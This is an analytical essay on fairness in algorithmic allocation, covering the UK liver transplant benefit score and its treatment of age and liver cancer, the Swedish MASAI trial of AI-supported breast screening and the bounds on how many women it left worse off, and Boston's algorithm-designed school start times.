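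Raising the limit to ten years would not change the order, because both patients would still get full credit after the transplant and the older one would stay ahead by the same 1.7 years. The younger patient would move ahead only if the limit reached about 12 years. In real data, the change would be more gradual, because some older patients die between five and ten years after a transplant.

However, the lifetime figures exaggerate what the younger patient loses when the older one gets this liver, because the younger patient may get another. Suppose one liver is available today and a second will arrive in a year. If the younger patient takes today's liver, the older patient dies before the second arrives. If the older patient takes it, the younger one lives to receive the second, and both get a transplant. This is a good argument for giving priority to whoever cannot wait, whatever their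 ages.

The argument is weaker if more urgent patients keep joining the list and overtaking her. She may then wait until she is extremely ill, or die waiting. The score doesn't account for a later transplant or repeated overtaking, because it compares a transplant now with no transplant for five years.

### Equal illness, unequal scores

Researchers tested the score in 2024 on the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers added some representative synthetic data for details missing from routine records, then calculated the score each patient would have received.

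| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Median UKELD (severity of illness) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Median Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by the severity scores that the United States and the Eurotransplant countries use, but the older group's median benefit score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference came from the prediction that younger patients could survive more than three times as long without a transplant. The five-year limit leaves little room for the groups to differ in survival after a transplant.

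Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to receive an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum severity for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent, to reach such a score. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not give similar priority by age. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that most countries rank patients by urgency alone, partly because survival after a transplant is hard to predict.

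Giving older patients higher scores may be justified. The same blood test results may indicate greater danger in an older patient, and if so, a score that ignored age would let more older people die. The change also seems to have corrected an earlier imbalance, since death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups after 2018. So the important question is whether the gap between 263 and 861 days is real.

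NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper, contains two reasons for doubt. One is that few patients are still waiting after two years, so the models have little data for estimating survival in years three to five. This affects younger patients most, because more of their predicted survival falls in those years.

Doctors used to give livers to the sickest patients, who then dropped out of the data on survival without a transplant. The patients who remained were healthier, which made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving the remaining patients extra weight. If eight of ten similar patients had a transplant, each of the other two would count five times. But the correction works only if the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices. If doctors often rescued young patients because of symptoms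 that nobody recorded, the score would overestimate how long young patients can survive without a transplant. Similar gaps in older patients' records would have the opposite effect on the comparison, so knowing that this bias exists doesn't tell us how much of the gap between age groups is false.

### Did the score save lives?

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared national records from before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell by more than chance would easily explain, and patients survived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after a transplant did not get worse.

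The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 10% to 11% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the change, and 6% to 12% in the years since. Within two years of joining, the share was 12% to 14% before and 9% to 14% after. Survival one year after a transplant has not differed significantly.

The best years were therefore clearly better than before, and the worst were about the same or slightly worse. The improvement was smaller than in the simulation, where deaths and removals roughly halved. Some shortfall was predictable, because the simulation applied the score to livers from both types of donor, while the real scheme covers only one.

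A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of any improvement was due to the score, because the whole country changed at once and no patients remained under the old rules for comparison. The scheme replaced local zones with national offers when it introduced the score, and in the simulation a national ranking by need achieved most of the gain. The pandemic then halted offers to named patients for more than three months in 2020, and the statisticians revised the score in 2022.

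The score may have done better than the raw percentages imply. Surgeons transplanted 1,017 livers in the year before the change and an average of about 880 a year afterwards, a fall of 13%, while the number of new patients hardly changed. Fewer transplants would normally lead to more deaths on the waiting list, but in most years deaths do not seem to have increased much. Better care of waiting patients could also explain this.

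The 2018 scheme as a whole probably prevented some deaths, at least at first. The evidence that the benefit score did more than a simpler national ranking would have is much weaker. There is even less evidence about whether the score achieved its stated purpose of increasing years of life, because survival at one year does not show whether recipients lived for another nine years or another 24.

### The dispute over cancer patients

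By late 2019, the committee monitoring the scheme was also worried that patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, were getting few offers.

A score of this kind could underrate people with liver cancer, because many of them have livers that still work fairly well. In the data behind the revised score, the median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21 for patients with liver cancer and 57 for other patients. The main danger for patients with liver cancer is that the tumour will grow until a transplant is no longer possible. The original model's estimate of that risk was based on just 660 registrations, with especially little data after two years.

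NHS Blood and Transplant responded by setting up a working group, which ran 14 simulations and tracked how often a cancer patient came top of the list. The group used data from more recent patients, kept only factors that clearly predicted survival, and replaced the weakest part of the waiting-list estimates with one informed by other registries. The new version of the score took effect in October 2022, almost three years after the group began work.

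In March 2023 *The Lancet* published a letter titled *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, and the exchange continued that July. Two years later, patient organisations were still asking whether the adjustment for cancer patients had worked.

Such problems are hard for patients to notice because they can't easily see or check their own scores. In September 2019, an untested software change altered how many patients appeared in the rankings, and staff removed it eight days later. A patient who missed an offer that week would have had no obvious way of knowing. Correcting the score for cancer patients also moves other people down the list, and those people are just as unlikely to find out.

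### The review and the next change

In April 2025 the seven patient organisations asked for a published, independently checked algorithm and a review of how it uses age. They also wanted quality of life to count. Some patients told the organisations they had spent years too ill to work while others on the list received livers.

PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the review's draft report, describes several of the draft's recommendations. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in young adults. The draft recommended a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to UKELD. It said the new score should not use age "as an unadjusted variable", so the score could still include age in some adjusted form. The draft also proposed an appeals process, a calculator for checking scores,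 and exception points, which are extra points for patients whose condition the standard score underrates.

The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. That work was still under way in 2026, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published that July, describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

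#### Who would lose?

A change that helps younger patients will leave fewer livers for older ones. Suppose that 100 older and 100 younger patients are equally ill according to blood tests, and that 100 livers become available this year. Without a transplant, half of the older patients and a fifth of the younger ones would die. A transplant would give each older patient another 10 years of life and each younger patient another 25.

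| Rule | Livers to older, younger | Deaths among older, younger | Total deaths | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age raises priority | 70, 30 | 15, 14 | 29 | 500 |
| Age has no effect | 50, 50 | 25, 10 | 35 | 500 |

Removing age from the score moves 20 livers from older patients to younger ones. Ten of the older patients die as a result, while four of the younger patients who would have died survive. There are six more deaths, but the number of years of life lost is the same, because each younger patient who dies loses more years.

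The result depends on the prediction for older patients. If only 40% of older patients without a transplant would die, removing age causes four more deaths but saves 20 years of life. The dispute over 263 and 861 days and the choice between counting lives and counting years therefore both affect which rule passes the net-benefit test. The designers' simulation for 2013 can't show which rule passes, because their need rule also used age. NHS Blood and Transplant would have to run a new simulation without age and report deaths and waiting times separately for each age group.

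The no-individual-loss rule would have let younger patients block the new score in 2018, and it would now let older patients block its replacement. The rule favours a different group each time only because a different system is already in place, even though neither group's illness has changed. Most people who join the list leave it within a couple of years, so hardly any of today's younger patients ever held the position that the score took away. They can still object that they are as ill as older patients ranked above them, but that objection is about how the system treats them now.

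Some older patients on the list would lose a position they already hold. A hold-harmless guarantee could let them keep their existing score when the new system starts, and it would expire fairly quickly as they left the list. But new patients would wait longer as a result. The supply of livers may also be tightening, since Independent Living's *Organ donation* (2026) reports a sharp fall in donors across the UK.

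#### Compensation from the other livers

The old local system still applies to livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. Centres choose who receives them, so doctors can give one to a patient who keeps missing out under the score. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members and wants it to continue until the revised system has proved fair. Livers from these donors made up about 19% of transplants in the year before the 2018 change and 26% afterwards.

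This compensation is imperfect, though. NHS Blood and Transplant estimates that such a liver is about twice as likely to fail, so a younger patient may get a transplant sooner only by accepting more risk. The compensation also depends on what her centre decides. Money could cover another part of the loss. One patient who waited more than three years lost their income and received no government benefits. The state could have provided financial support without denying anyone else a liver.

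### An earlier death or a longer wait

So far the example counts only deaths. Most younger patients who lose a place in the ranking survive but wait longer in poor health. The net-benefit test adds these waits together, so enough of them could outweigh an older patient's death.

Several philosophers reject this kind of sum. In "Equality" (1979), Thomas Nagel proposed comparing people's claims in pairs and giving priority to the most urgent one. T. M. Scanlon defended a related view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him now would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

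By the same reasoning, a patient who will die this month without a transplant should come before any number of patients who would each wait another month. This supports giving considerable priority to people who cannot wait, and is a better argument for the 2018 scheme than the total number of patient-years.

But some waits are much worse than others. By the second year, the patient who waited more than three years was too ill to do much besides sleep. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned to end their life if things got any worse. It would be wrong to treat losses like these as an inconvenience.

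Alex Voorhoeve's "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014) defends a middle position in which smaller claims can add up against a larger one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. A claim is relevant, roughly, if the person who has it could permissibly avoid their own loss instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Few people would think it acceptable to let a stranger die to avoid one more month of waiting, but it is much less clear that someone must accept three more years of severe illness to save a stranger.

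The distribution of waiting therefore matters. Suppose the score prevents one death but adds a total of 300 months to patients' time on the list. If 300 patients each wait a month longer, Voorhoeve's view favours preventing the death. If eight patients each wait about three years longer, their claims may count together and could outweigh preventing the death. The net-benefit test would rate the two cases almost equally, and the average waiting time would not distinguish them either.

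Waiting is also dangerous. In the example, the age-weighted rule leads to four more deaths among younger patients than the rule that ignores age. These younger patients have claims at least as strong as those of the older patients who would otherwise die, and many people would say stronger, because they lose more of their lives. The health economist Alan Williams argued in 1997 that someone who has not yet had a "fair innings" should get some priority over someone who has. Someone who favours treating all ages equally can reply that a 64-year-old has as much reason to want to live as a 35-year-old.

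Comparing the severity of claims therefore gives a strong reason not to let an older patient die so that younger ones can avoid short waits, but it doesn't settle the choice between an older and a younger patient who will both die without this liver. To make that choice, a health service has to decide how much the years after a transplant should count. Adopting the five-year limit settled that question without anyone having to defend the answer as a view about age.

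### Can a transplant list disadvantage nobody?

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2024) says its statisticians are helping with any changes that follow from the review "to make sure that no patients are disadvantaged". The organisation repeated the phrase in late 2025. Read literally, this is the no-individual-loss rule, which no new ranking can satisfy while there are too few livers.

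The phrase might mean that no group should do worse than another, but groups that are equal in one respect can be unequal in another. When age raises priority in the example, about the same share of each age group dies, but older patients get 70% of the livers. When age has no effect, the groups get equal numbers of livers, but 25% of the older patients die, compared with 10% of the younger ones. As long as older patients are more likely to die while waiting, no rule can equalise both the number of livers each group gets and the share of each group that dies. The same public body faced a version of this problem with hearts in December 2026, when it gave children more priority for adult donor hearts. Children had been waiting five times longer than adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

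The scheme already guarantees one small group access to livers. Some patients have rare conditions (variant syndromes) that can ruin their lives without making an early death likely, so a score based on survival would almost always put them last. The computer therefore sends a fixed proportion of livers, chosen at random, to a separate list for them. The planned proportion was 3%, to match their share of new patients, but over the first ninety months it came to 10%. The group's access doesn't depend on its members gaining the most years, but each liver sent to their list is one fewer for patients on the main list.

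A more achievable aim is that no patient should lose out because of a mistake, or because the score leaves out something important about her illness. The appeals process and the calculator would help with this if patients can use them in time. A successful appeal would still move someone else down the list, but that person would lose a place that a more accurate score would not have given her.

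## Breast screening in Sweden: an algorithm that decides who is read twice

Because livers are scarce, any new way of ranking patients moves some of them down the list. In breast screening, finding one woman's cancer does not stop a radiologist from finding another's, so an algorithm could in principle help some women and harm none. A large randomised trial in Sweden suggests that screening with an algorithm is at least as safe on average as screening without one. But even a trial of this kind cannot show how many women, if any, the algorithm left worse off.

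### One radiologist or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The second reading takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

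The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a way to save some of that time. For half of the women, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious areas, which they looked at after first reading the image unmarked. A radiologist always made the final decision to recall a woman for more tests. The other half of the women had two readers and no AI.

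The program's makers had calibrated it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of mammograms, but in the trial only 7.2% scored that high. So about 92% of women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. These women are the most likely to be worse off under the new system, although their one reader had some help from the program.

### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the cancers that appeared later.

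| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, so the researchers made them the trial's main outcome. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. An expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that this difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

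Lång and colleagues had decided in advance to call the new system "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, so it passed narrowly. They say they chose this margin by considering interval cancers together with workload. The margin is therefore a kind of net-benefit test, in which saved reading time can make up for some missed cancers. In a programme that screens a million women, a 20% increase would mean about 350 more interval cancers. The result looks better than that, but a system that caused 10% more interval cancers could have passed in a larger trial.

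The 76 extra cancers found at screening are mostly good news, but not necessarily for every woman. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the difference may be luck, and some of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused any trouble, and a woman treated unnecessarily for one of those would be worse off because the program worked as intended.

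Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are especially likely to be harmless, so this problem may be small. But it is a reason not to rely too much on the trial's finding that screening detected 80.5% of all diagnosed cancers with AI and 73.8% without. That percentage would have risen even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

### Why a trial cannot count the losers

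The limit on harm from switching medical treatments applies to screening too. If a good outcome has probability p₀ under the old system and p₁ under the new one, the share harmed cannot be larger than p₀ or 1 − p₁. There is also a lower limit, because if good outcomes become less common, at least p₀ − p₁ of the population must have lost one. So

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus 2022) shows that no amount of data can narrow this range unless researchers also know something about the individuals. Suppose 80% of people do well under the old system and 85% under the new, so that 15 in every 100 do badly under the new one. If all 15 would also have done badly under the old system, five people gain and nobody loses. If all 15 would have done well under it, 20 people gain and 15 lose. A trial would produce the same two percentages in either case.

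In MASAI, a good outcome means no interval cancer during follow-up. The share of women harmed is then between zero and 1.55 per 1,000, or between none and all 82 of the women in the AI group who had an interval cancer. If none were harmed, the AI system prevented about 11 interval cancers. If all 82 were harmed, a second reader would have caught their cancers, and the AI system prevented about 93 interval cancers in other women.

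These figures do not account for uncertainty in the trial's rates. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the confidence interval for the change runs from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. If the true change was an increase, AI-supported screening must have left some women worse off.

#### A rough guess at the number

The upper extreme is not medically plausible, because a second radiologist can catch only what is visible on the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). At the same rate, about 25 of the 82 Swedish women would have had signs that a second reader could see.

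The meta-analysis gives another rough estimate. At 0.44 per 1,000, second readers would have found about 23 cancers that first readers missed among the 53,043 women. But many of the women with those cancers kept their second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of cancers found at screening. If that also holds for cancers that only a second reader catches, about three women in the AI group lost the reader who would have found their cancer. The number could be higher, since cancers that are hard for a radiologist to see may also be hard for the program to detect, or lower, since the program may have helped first readers find some of them.

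A programme could avoid this kind of loss by adding the algorithm and keeping both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this. Mammograms above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This is close to a one-way rule for women with cancer, although some healthy women may have extra tests. But it saves no reading time. Restoring the second reading for everyone in MASAI who lost it would take about 49,000 readings. That is more than 2,000 readings per cancer if the extra readings found all 23, and about 16,000 if they found three.

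#### What personal details can add

Kallus's main result is that the bounds can tighten when researchers know people's characteristics. Suppose the overall success rates are again 80% and 85%, but the rate rises from 70% to 90% for half of the people and falls from 90% to 80% for the other half. At least a tenth of the second half must have been made worse off, which is 5% of the whole population, whereas the lower bound without the breakdown was zero.

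Kallus applied this to a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Switching from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. But once Kallus took account of people's characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero. Some people would therefore be worse off, though nobody could say exactly who. Group averages can serve as a warning, because if a group's average falls, somebody in it must be worse off.

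In MASAI, screening with AI found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 without AI), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. If the difference is real, about nine women had a lobular cancer that two readers would have found and the new system did not. But the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Should a programme minimise the share harmed?

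Someone who cares about individual losses might want programmes to limit the share of women harmed, even if they can only estimate it. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud point out that such a limit will in general mean more deaths. Suppose a new system would save 20 women who would die under the old one, but five others would die who would have survived. A programme that allows at most three such deaths would have to keep the old system, and 15 more women would die than under the new one.

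Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a stranger problem, which is that comparing options by how many people they harm can lead in a circle. They imagine three options for people with a dormant tuberculosis infection:

- *No treatment.* A sixth die within a year and the others still have the dormant infection.
- *Strong antibiotics.* Half are cured, with side effects, and half develop an infection that resists even strong drugs.
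- *Weak antibiotics.* A sixth are cured without side effects and the others develop an infection that resists weak drugs.

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a new option helped at least as many people as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment, and repeat this forever.

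The problem arises because the comparison counts how many people do worse but not how much worse. This matters for screening because the software changes often. In the Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87%. If a programme compares each version only with the one before, a series of changes that each seem harmless could leave women worse off than with two radiologists. Comparing average outcomes avoids the circle, provided the programme scores those outcomes the same way each time.

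### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Defenders of the new system can say that nobody knows in advance whose cancer it will miss. The trial's best estimate is that the system lowers a woman's risk of an interval cancer from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. A woman who knows nothing that sets her apart from others therefore has a reason to prefer the AI system, even if it later misses her cancer.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends this way of thinking in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a permanent disability. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick thinks using it is permissible because it gives every child better prospects.

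T. M. Scanlon's original view was closer to judging by outcomes. If we can foresee that a policy will leave somebody badly hurt, that person's complaint counts in full, however unlikely she was to be the one hurt. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the difference with an example. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris. If we judge by prospects, the risk to each is too small to outweigh the benefits of flying. But about ten people will be badly injured, and no passenger would lose nearly as much by staying at home, so judging by outcomes counts against allowing the flights. Elizabeth Ashford objects that this reasoning would rule out many ordinary activities.

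The two views disagree less about MASAI than about air travel, because some women's cancers will be missed whether or not the programme uses AI. A woman whose cancer only a second reader would have caught has a serious complaint against the new system, but so does a woman whose cancer only the AI would have flagged against the old one. If their complaints are equally strong, it seems reasonable to choose the system with fewer of them.

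The disagreement would matter for a system that used the 20% margin. Suppose it led to slightly more interval cancers but gave every woman her results a week sooner. Each woman might accept that trade in advance. But if we judge by outcomes, a woman whose cancer was found too late has lost far more than anyone gained from a quicker result. This is the same comparison of claims by severity as for liver patients. The programme could justify her loss only if radiologists used the time they saved to prevent equally serious harm.

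James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, raises the worry that judging by prospects alone becomes hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. If every woman has the same risk, the system that is best for each woman in advance is also the one with the fewest cancers in total. Judging by prospects gives individuals extra protection only when their risks differ.

#### Women who know they are at higher risk

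The averages in MASAI are compatible with a loss for some groups. Suppose the risk of an interval cancer falls from 1.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 for 90% of women but rises from 2.3 to 2.9 for the 10% with some known trait. The overall rates would be 1.76 and 1.55, as in the trial. The argument from prospects would not work for women with the trait, because their prospects would be worse.

Frick's theory does not require her to. In another version of the vaccine example, a third vaccine fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for 1,000 whom doctors can identify by a genetic trait. As many children die as with the second vaccine, but these 1,000 never had a chance of being protected, so nobody can tell them that the choice was in their interest.

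The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he argues that people have a presumptive right not to have others put them at risk. Others may override this right only when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it. A benefit to the average woman would therefore not be enough to justify worse screening for a woman with the trait. But she might do slightly worse at screening and still gain overall if the time radiologists saved meant quicker care when she needed it.

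An easier solution for screening is to keep two readers for anyone with the trait. In a programme of a million women, this would take about 100,000 readings and prevent 60 interval cancers if it restored the old risk. Those readings might find more cancers if used elsewhere. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) discusses this tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, and argues that judging by prospects fits our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not all.

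It is not clear that any such group exists. Dense breast tissue makes mammograms harder to read, but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, screening found 71% of cancers with AI and 60% without. Gommers and colleagues also saw an improvement across age groups, but false alarms were more common with AI among women aged 60 and over. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they cannot show separately that prospects improved for women with an immigrant background, who made up as much as 35% of the population they invited.

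The score creates another group. A woman who scores 4 is among the 92% who lose their second reader, and her prospects may now be slightly worse than under the old system. The argument from prospects works for her only if we ask what she would have accepted before the program scored her mammogram. That seems fair, because the score exists only as part of the system she is judging, whereas her age and breast density would be the same under either system. But anyone who argues this way should admit that the conclusion depends partly on the choice of moment.

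### Compensation for a missed cancer

Endörfer argues that judging by prospects gives too little to the people who are actually hurt. If an injury from falling debris is worth a million euros, a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth one euro. The theory could then allow paying one euro to everyone under the flight path and nothing more to a farmer who loses his arm. Endörfer calls this callous. A defender could reply that most people would rather have insurance than the euro. That seems right, but the farmer's compensation would then depend on what people would choose to buy and not on what he has lost.

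Sweden already has insurance of this kind for medical injuries. Under the Patient Injury Act of 1996, healthcare providers must insure their patients, and injured patients do not have to prove negligence. The system, usually called no-fault, does not cover every bad result. For a missed diagnosis, the insurer pays only if an experienced specialist would have recognised the signs, and it covers the harm caused by the delay but not the cancer itself.

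This avoids the problem of identifying the losers, because the insurer does not have to work out what a second radiologist would have said. But it also means the payments don't match the losses from the new system. A woman with an obvious tumour on her mammogram can claim even if two readers would have missed it, while a woman with a very faint one probably cannot, even if an unusually sharp second reader would have found it. The legal baseline is competent care, much like the "due standard of care" that Sarvet and Stensrud discuss, rather than the care she would have received under the old system.

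ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers at the previous screening. That would be 16 to 25 of the 82 women in the AI group. Fewer would qualify for a payment, since it is easier to see a tumour when you know it is there.

A region could compensate all 82 women. The trial saved about 590 readings for each of them, so at an assumed five euros per reading, each could receive about 3,000 euros before deducting the cost of the software. That is very little compensation for a late cancer diagnosis. The savings could do more good if spent on faster diagnosis or on second readings where the risk is highest. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, so they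 will have to decide how to use the time it saves.

### A stricter standard for driverless cars

In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that the authorities should license driverless cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a "positive balance of risks". This standard is stricter than the margin in MASAI because convenience or lower costs cannot justify even a small increase in harm. The Swedish system probably meets the German standard on interval cancers alone, but the trial was too small to be sure.

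Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, meets it much more clearly. The company has published analyses in which its cars had around 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Even so, the cars almost certainly break the no-individual-loss rule. If Waymo's cars reduce injury crashes by 80%, they have 20 for every 100 that human drivers would have had. Anywhere from none to all of those 20 could be crashes that a human would have avoided. The true number is probably close to 20, because a crash depends on being in a particular place at a particular second, and a different driver would rarely have been there. Enforcing the rule would therefore mean accepting the 100 crashes with human drivers to prevent these 20.

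Besides considering totals, the German commission said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them. A pedestrian who never takes a driverless taxi can still benefit if it replaces a more dangerous human driver. But if the taxis injured fewer people overall and more cyclists, the cyclists would be in the same position as the women with the known trait. Cyclists would also be harder to exempt, because they cannot choose which cars drive past them, whereas a screening programme can give a woman her second reader back.

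## School start times in Boston: a timetable withdrawn after protest

In December 2017, Boston's public schools published a new timetable designed with the help of an algorithm. Anyone could look up how much earlier or later their child's school would start, so parents could see at once whether the change would hurt them. By contrast, a woman whose cancer the Swedish system misses will probably never know whether a second radiologist would have found it. The district withdrew the timetable about two weeks later, after protests.

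A bad start time is a much smaller loss than a night in jail or a late diagnosis. But the people made worse off in Boston knew it and could organise, so the case is useful for studying how much of the resistance to a new system comes from real losses and how much from attachment to the old one.

### Fitting start times to buses

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe two programs they developed for the district at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one to plan bus routes and one to choose start times. The two problems are connected because a Boston school bus carries pupils for one school at a time but can serve up to three schools in a morning if they start at different times. Suppose three schools need 20 buses each. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same 20 buses can serve all three. If they all start at 8:30, the district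 needs 60.

Most parents want school to start between 8:00 and 8:30, according to surveys cited in WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). The number of buses limits how many schools can start then, as the number of donor livers limits transplants, but a district can pay for more buses.

The routing program assigns pupils to stops and joins the stops into trips. It prepares several sets of trips for each school, then picks the combination that lets buses move most easily from one school to the next. The start-time program looks for the timetable with the lowest total penalty. In simplified notation, it minimises

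Σ_k w_k [ Σ_S a_k(S, t_S) + Σ_S,S′ b_k(S, t_S, S′, t_S′) ].

Here t_S is the start time of school S, and k indexes the district's goals. The term a_k is the penalty for one school's time, such as a high school starting before 8:00. The term b_k depends on the times of two schools, and mainly measures how easily one bus could serve both. The weight w_k is how much importance the district gives goal k. There are too many possible timetables to check all of them, so the program changes a few schools at a time, keeps the improvements and repeats.

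Somebody has to choose the goals and weights, and parents' preferences gave little guidance. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) shows the survey results for one large elementary school, where every possible start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. So even at one school, almost any change would break the no-individual-loss rule. Raising average satisfaction across the city was also expensive. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that each extra point on their preference score could require dozens more buses.

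After consulting the public, the district chose four goals: later starts for high schools, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, and transport savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to achieve them equitably. None of the four goals directly discouraged a 7:15 start for young children at an ordinary school. Moving an elementary school's finish from 4:10 to 1:55 would meet the second goal as well as moving it to 3:55.

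The program could have penalised any change to a school's current start time. But Ellen Goodman, a law professor, reports in The Regulatory Review that officials listed "minimizing overall change in the system" among the goals that had lost out to others. A large enough weight on that goal would have kept every school at its current time, and a moderate one would have traded some of the savings for less disruption. The district therefore chose to ignore current start times.

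### What the district kept and what it withdrew

The district adopted the bus routes in 2017. The program produced routes that could carry every pupil with 530 buses instead of 650, but the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, to make the transition smoother. That saved almost 5 million dollars a year. The average pupil's ride stayed at about 23 minutes, though some children may have had longer rides.

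The district was much less cautious with the timetable. The School Committee, which governs the district, unanimously approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and families saw their schools' new times the next day. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*, start times would change at about 84% of the 125 schools in autumn 2018.

| | Old timetable | December plan |
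|---|---|---|
| Secondary pupils starting after 8:00 | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |

Teenagers would have gained most from the timetable. Puberty shifts the body clock and makes it hard to fall asleep early, and researchers have linked early high-school starts to depression, obesity and worse academic results. Families with young children would have lost most. The Henderson School in Dorchester would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). Start times at seventeen elementary schools would have shifted by two hours or more. Some parents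 worried about small children waiting for a bus at 6:30 in the morning, and others about who would look after them from two in the afternoon. A single mother of five told the School Committee that she already could not afford after-school care.

The plan would also have harmed some of the high-school pupils it was meant to help. A later start means a later finish, which would have left them less time for sport or paid work.

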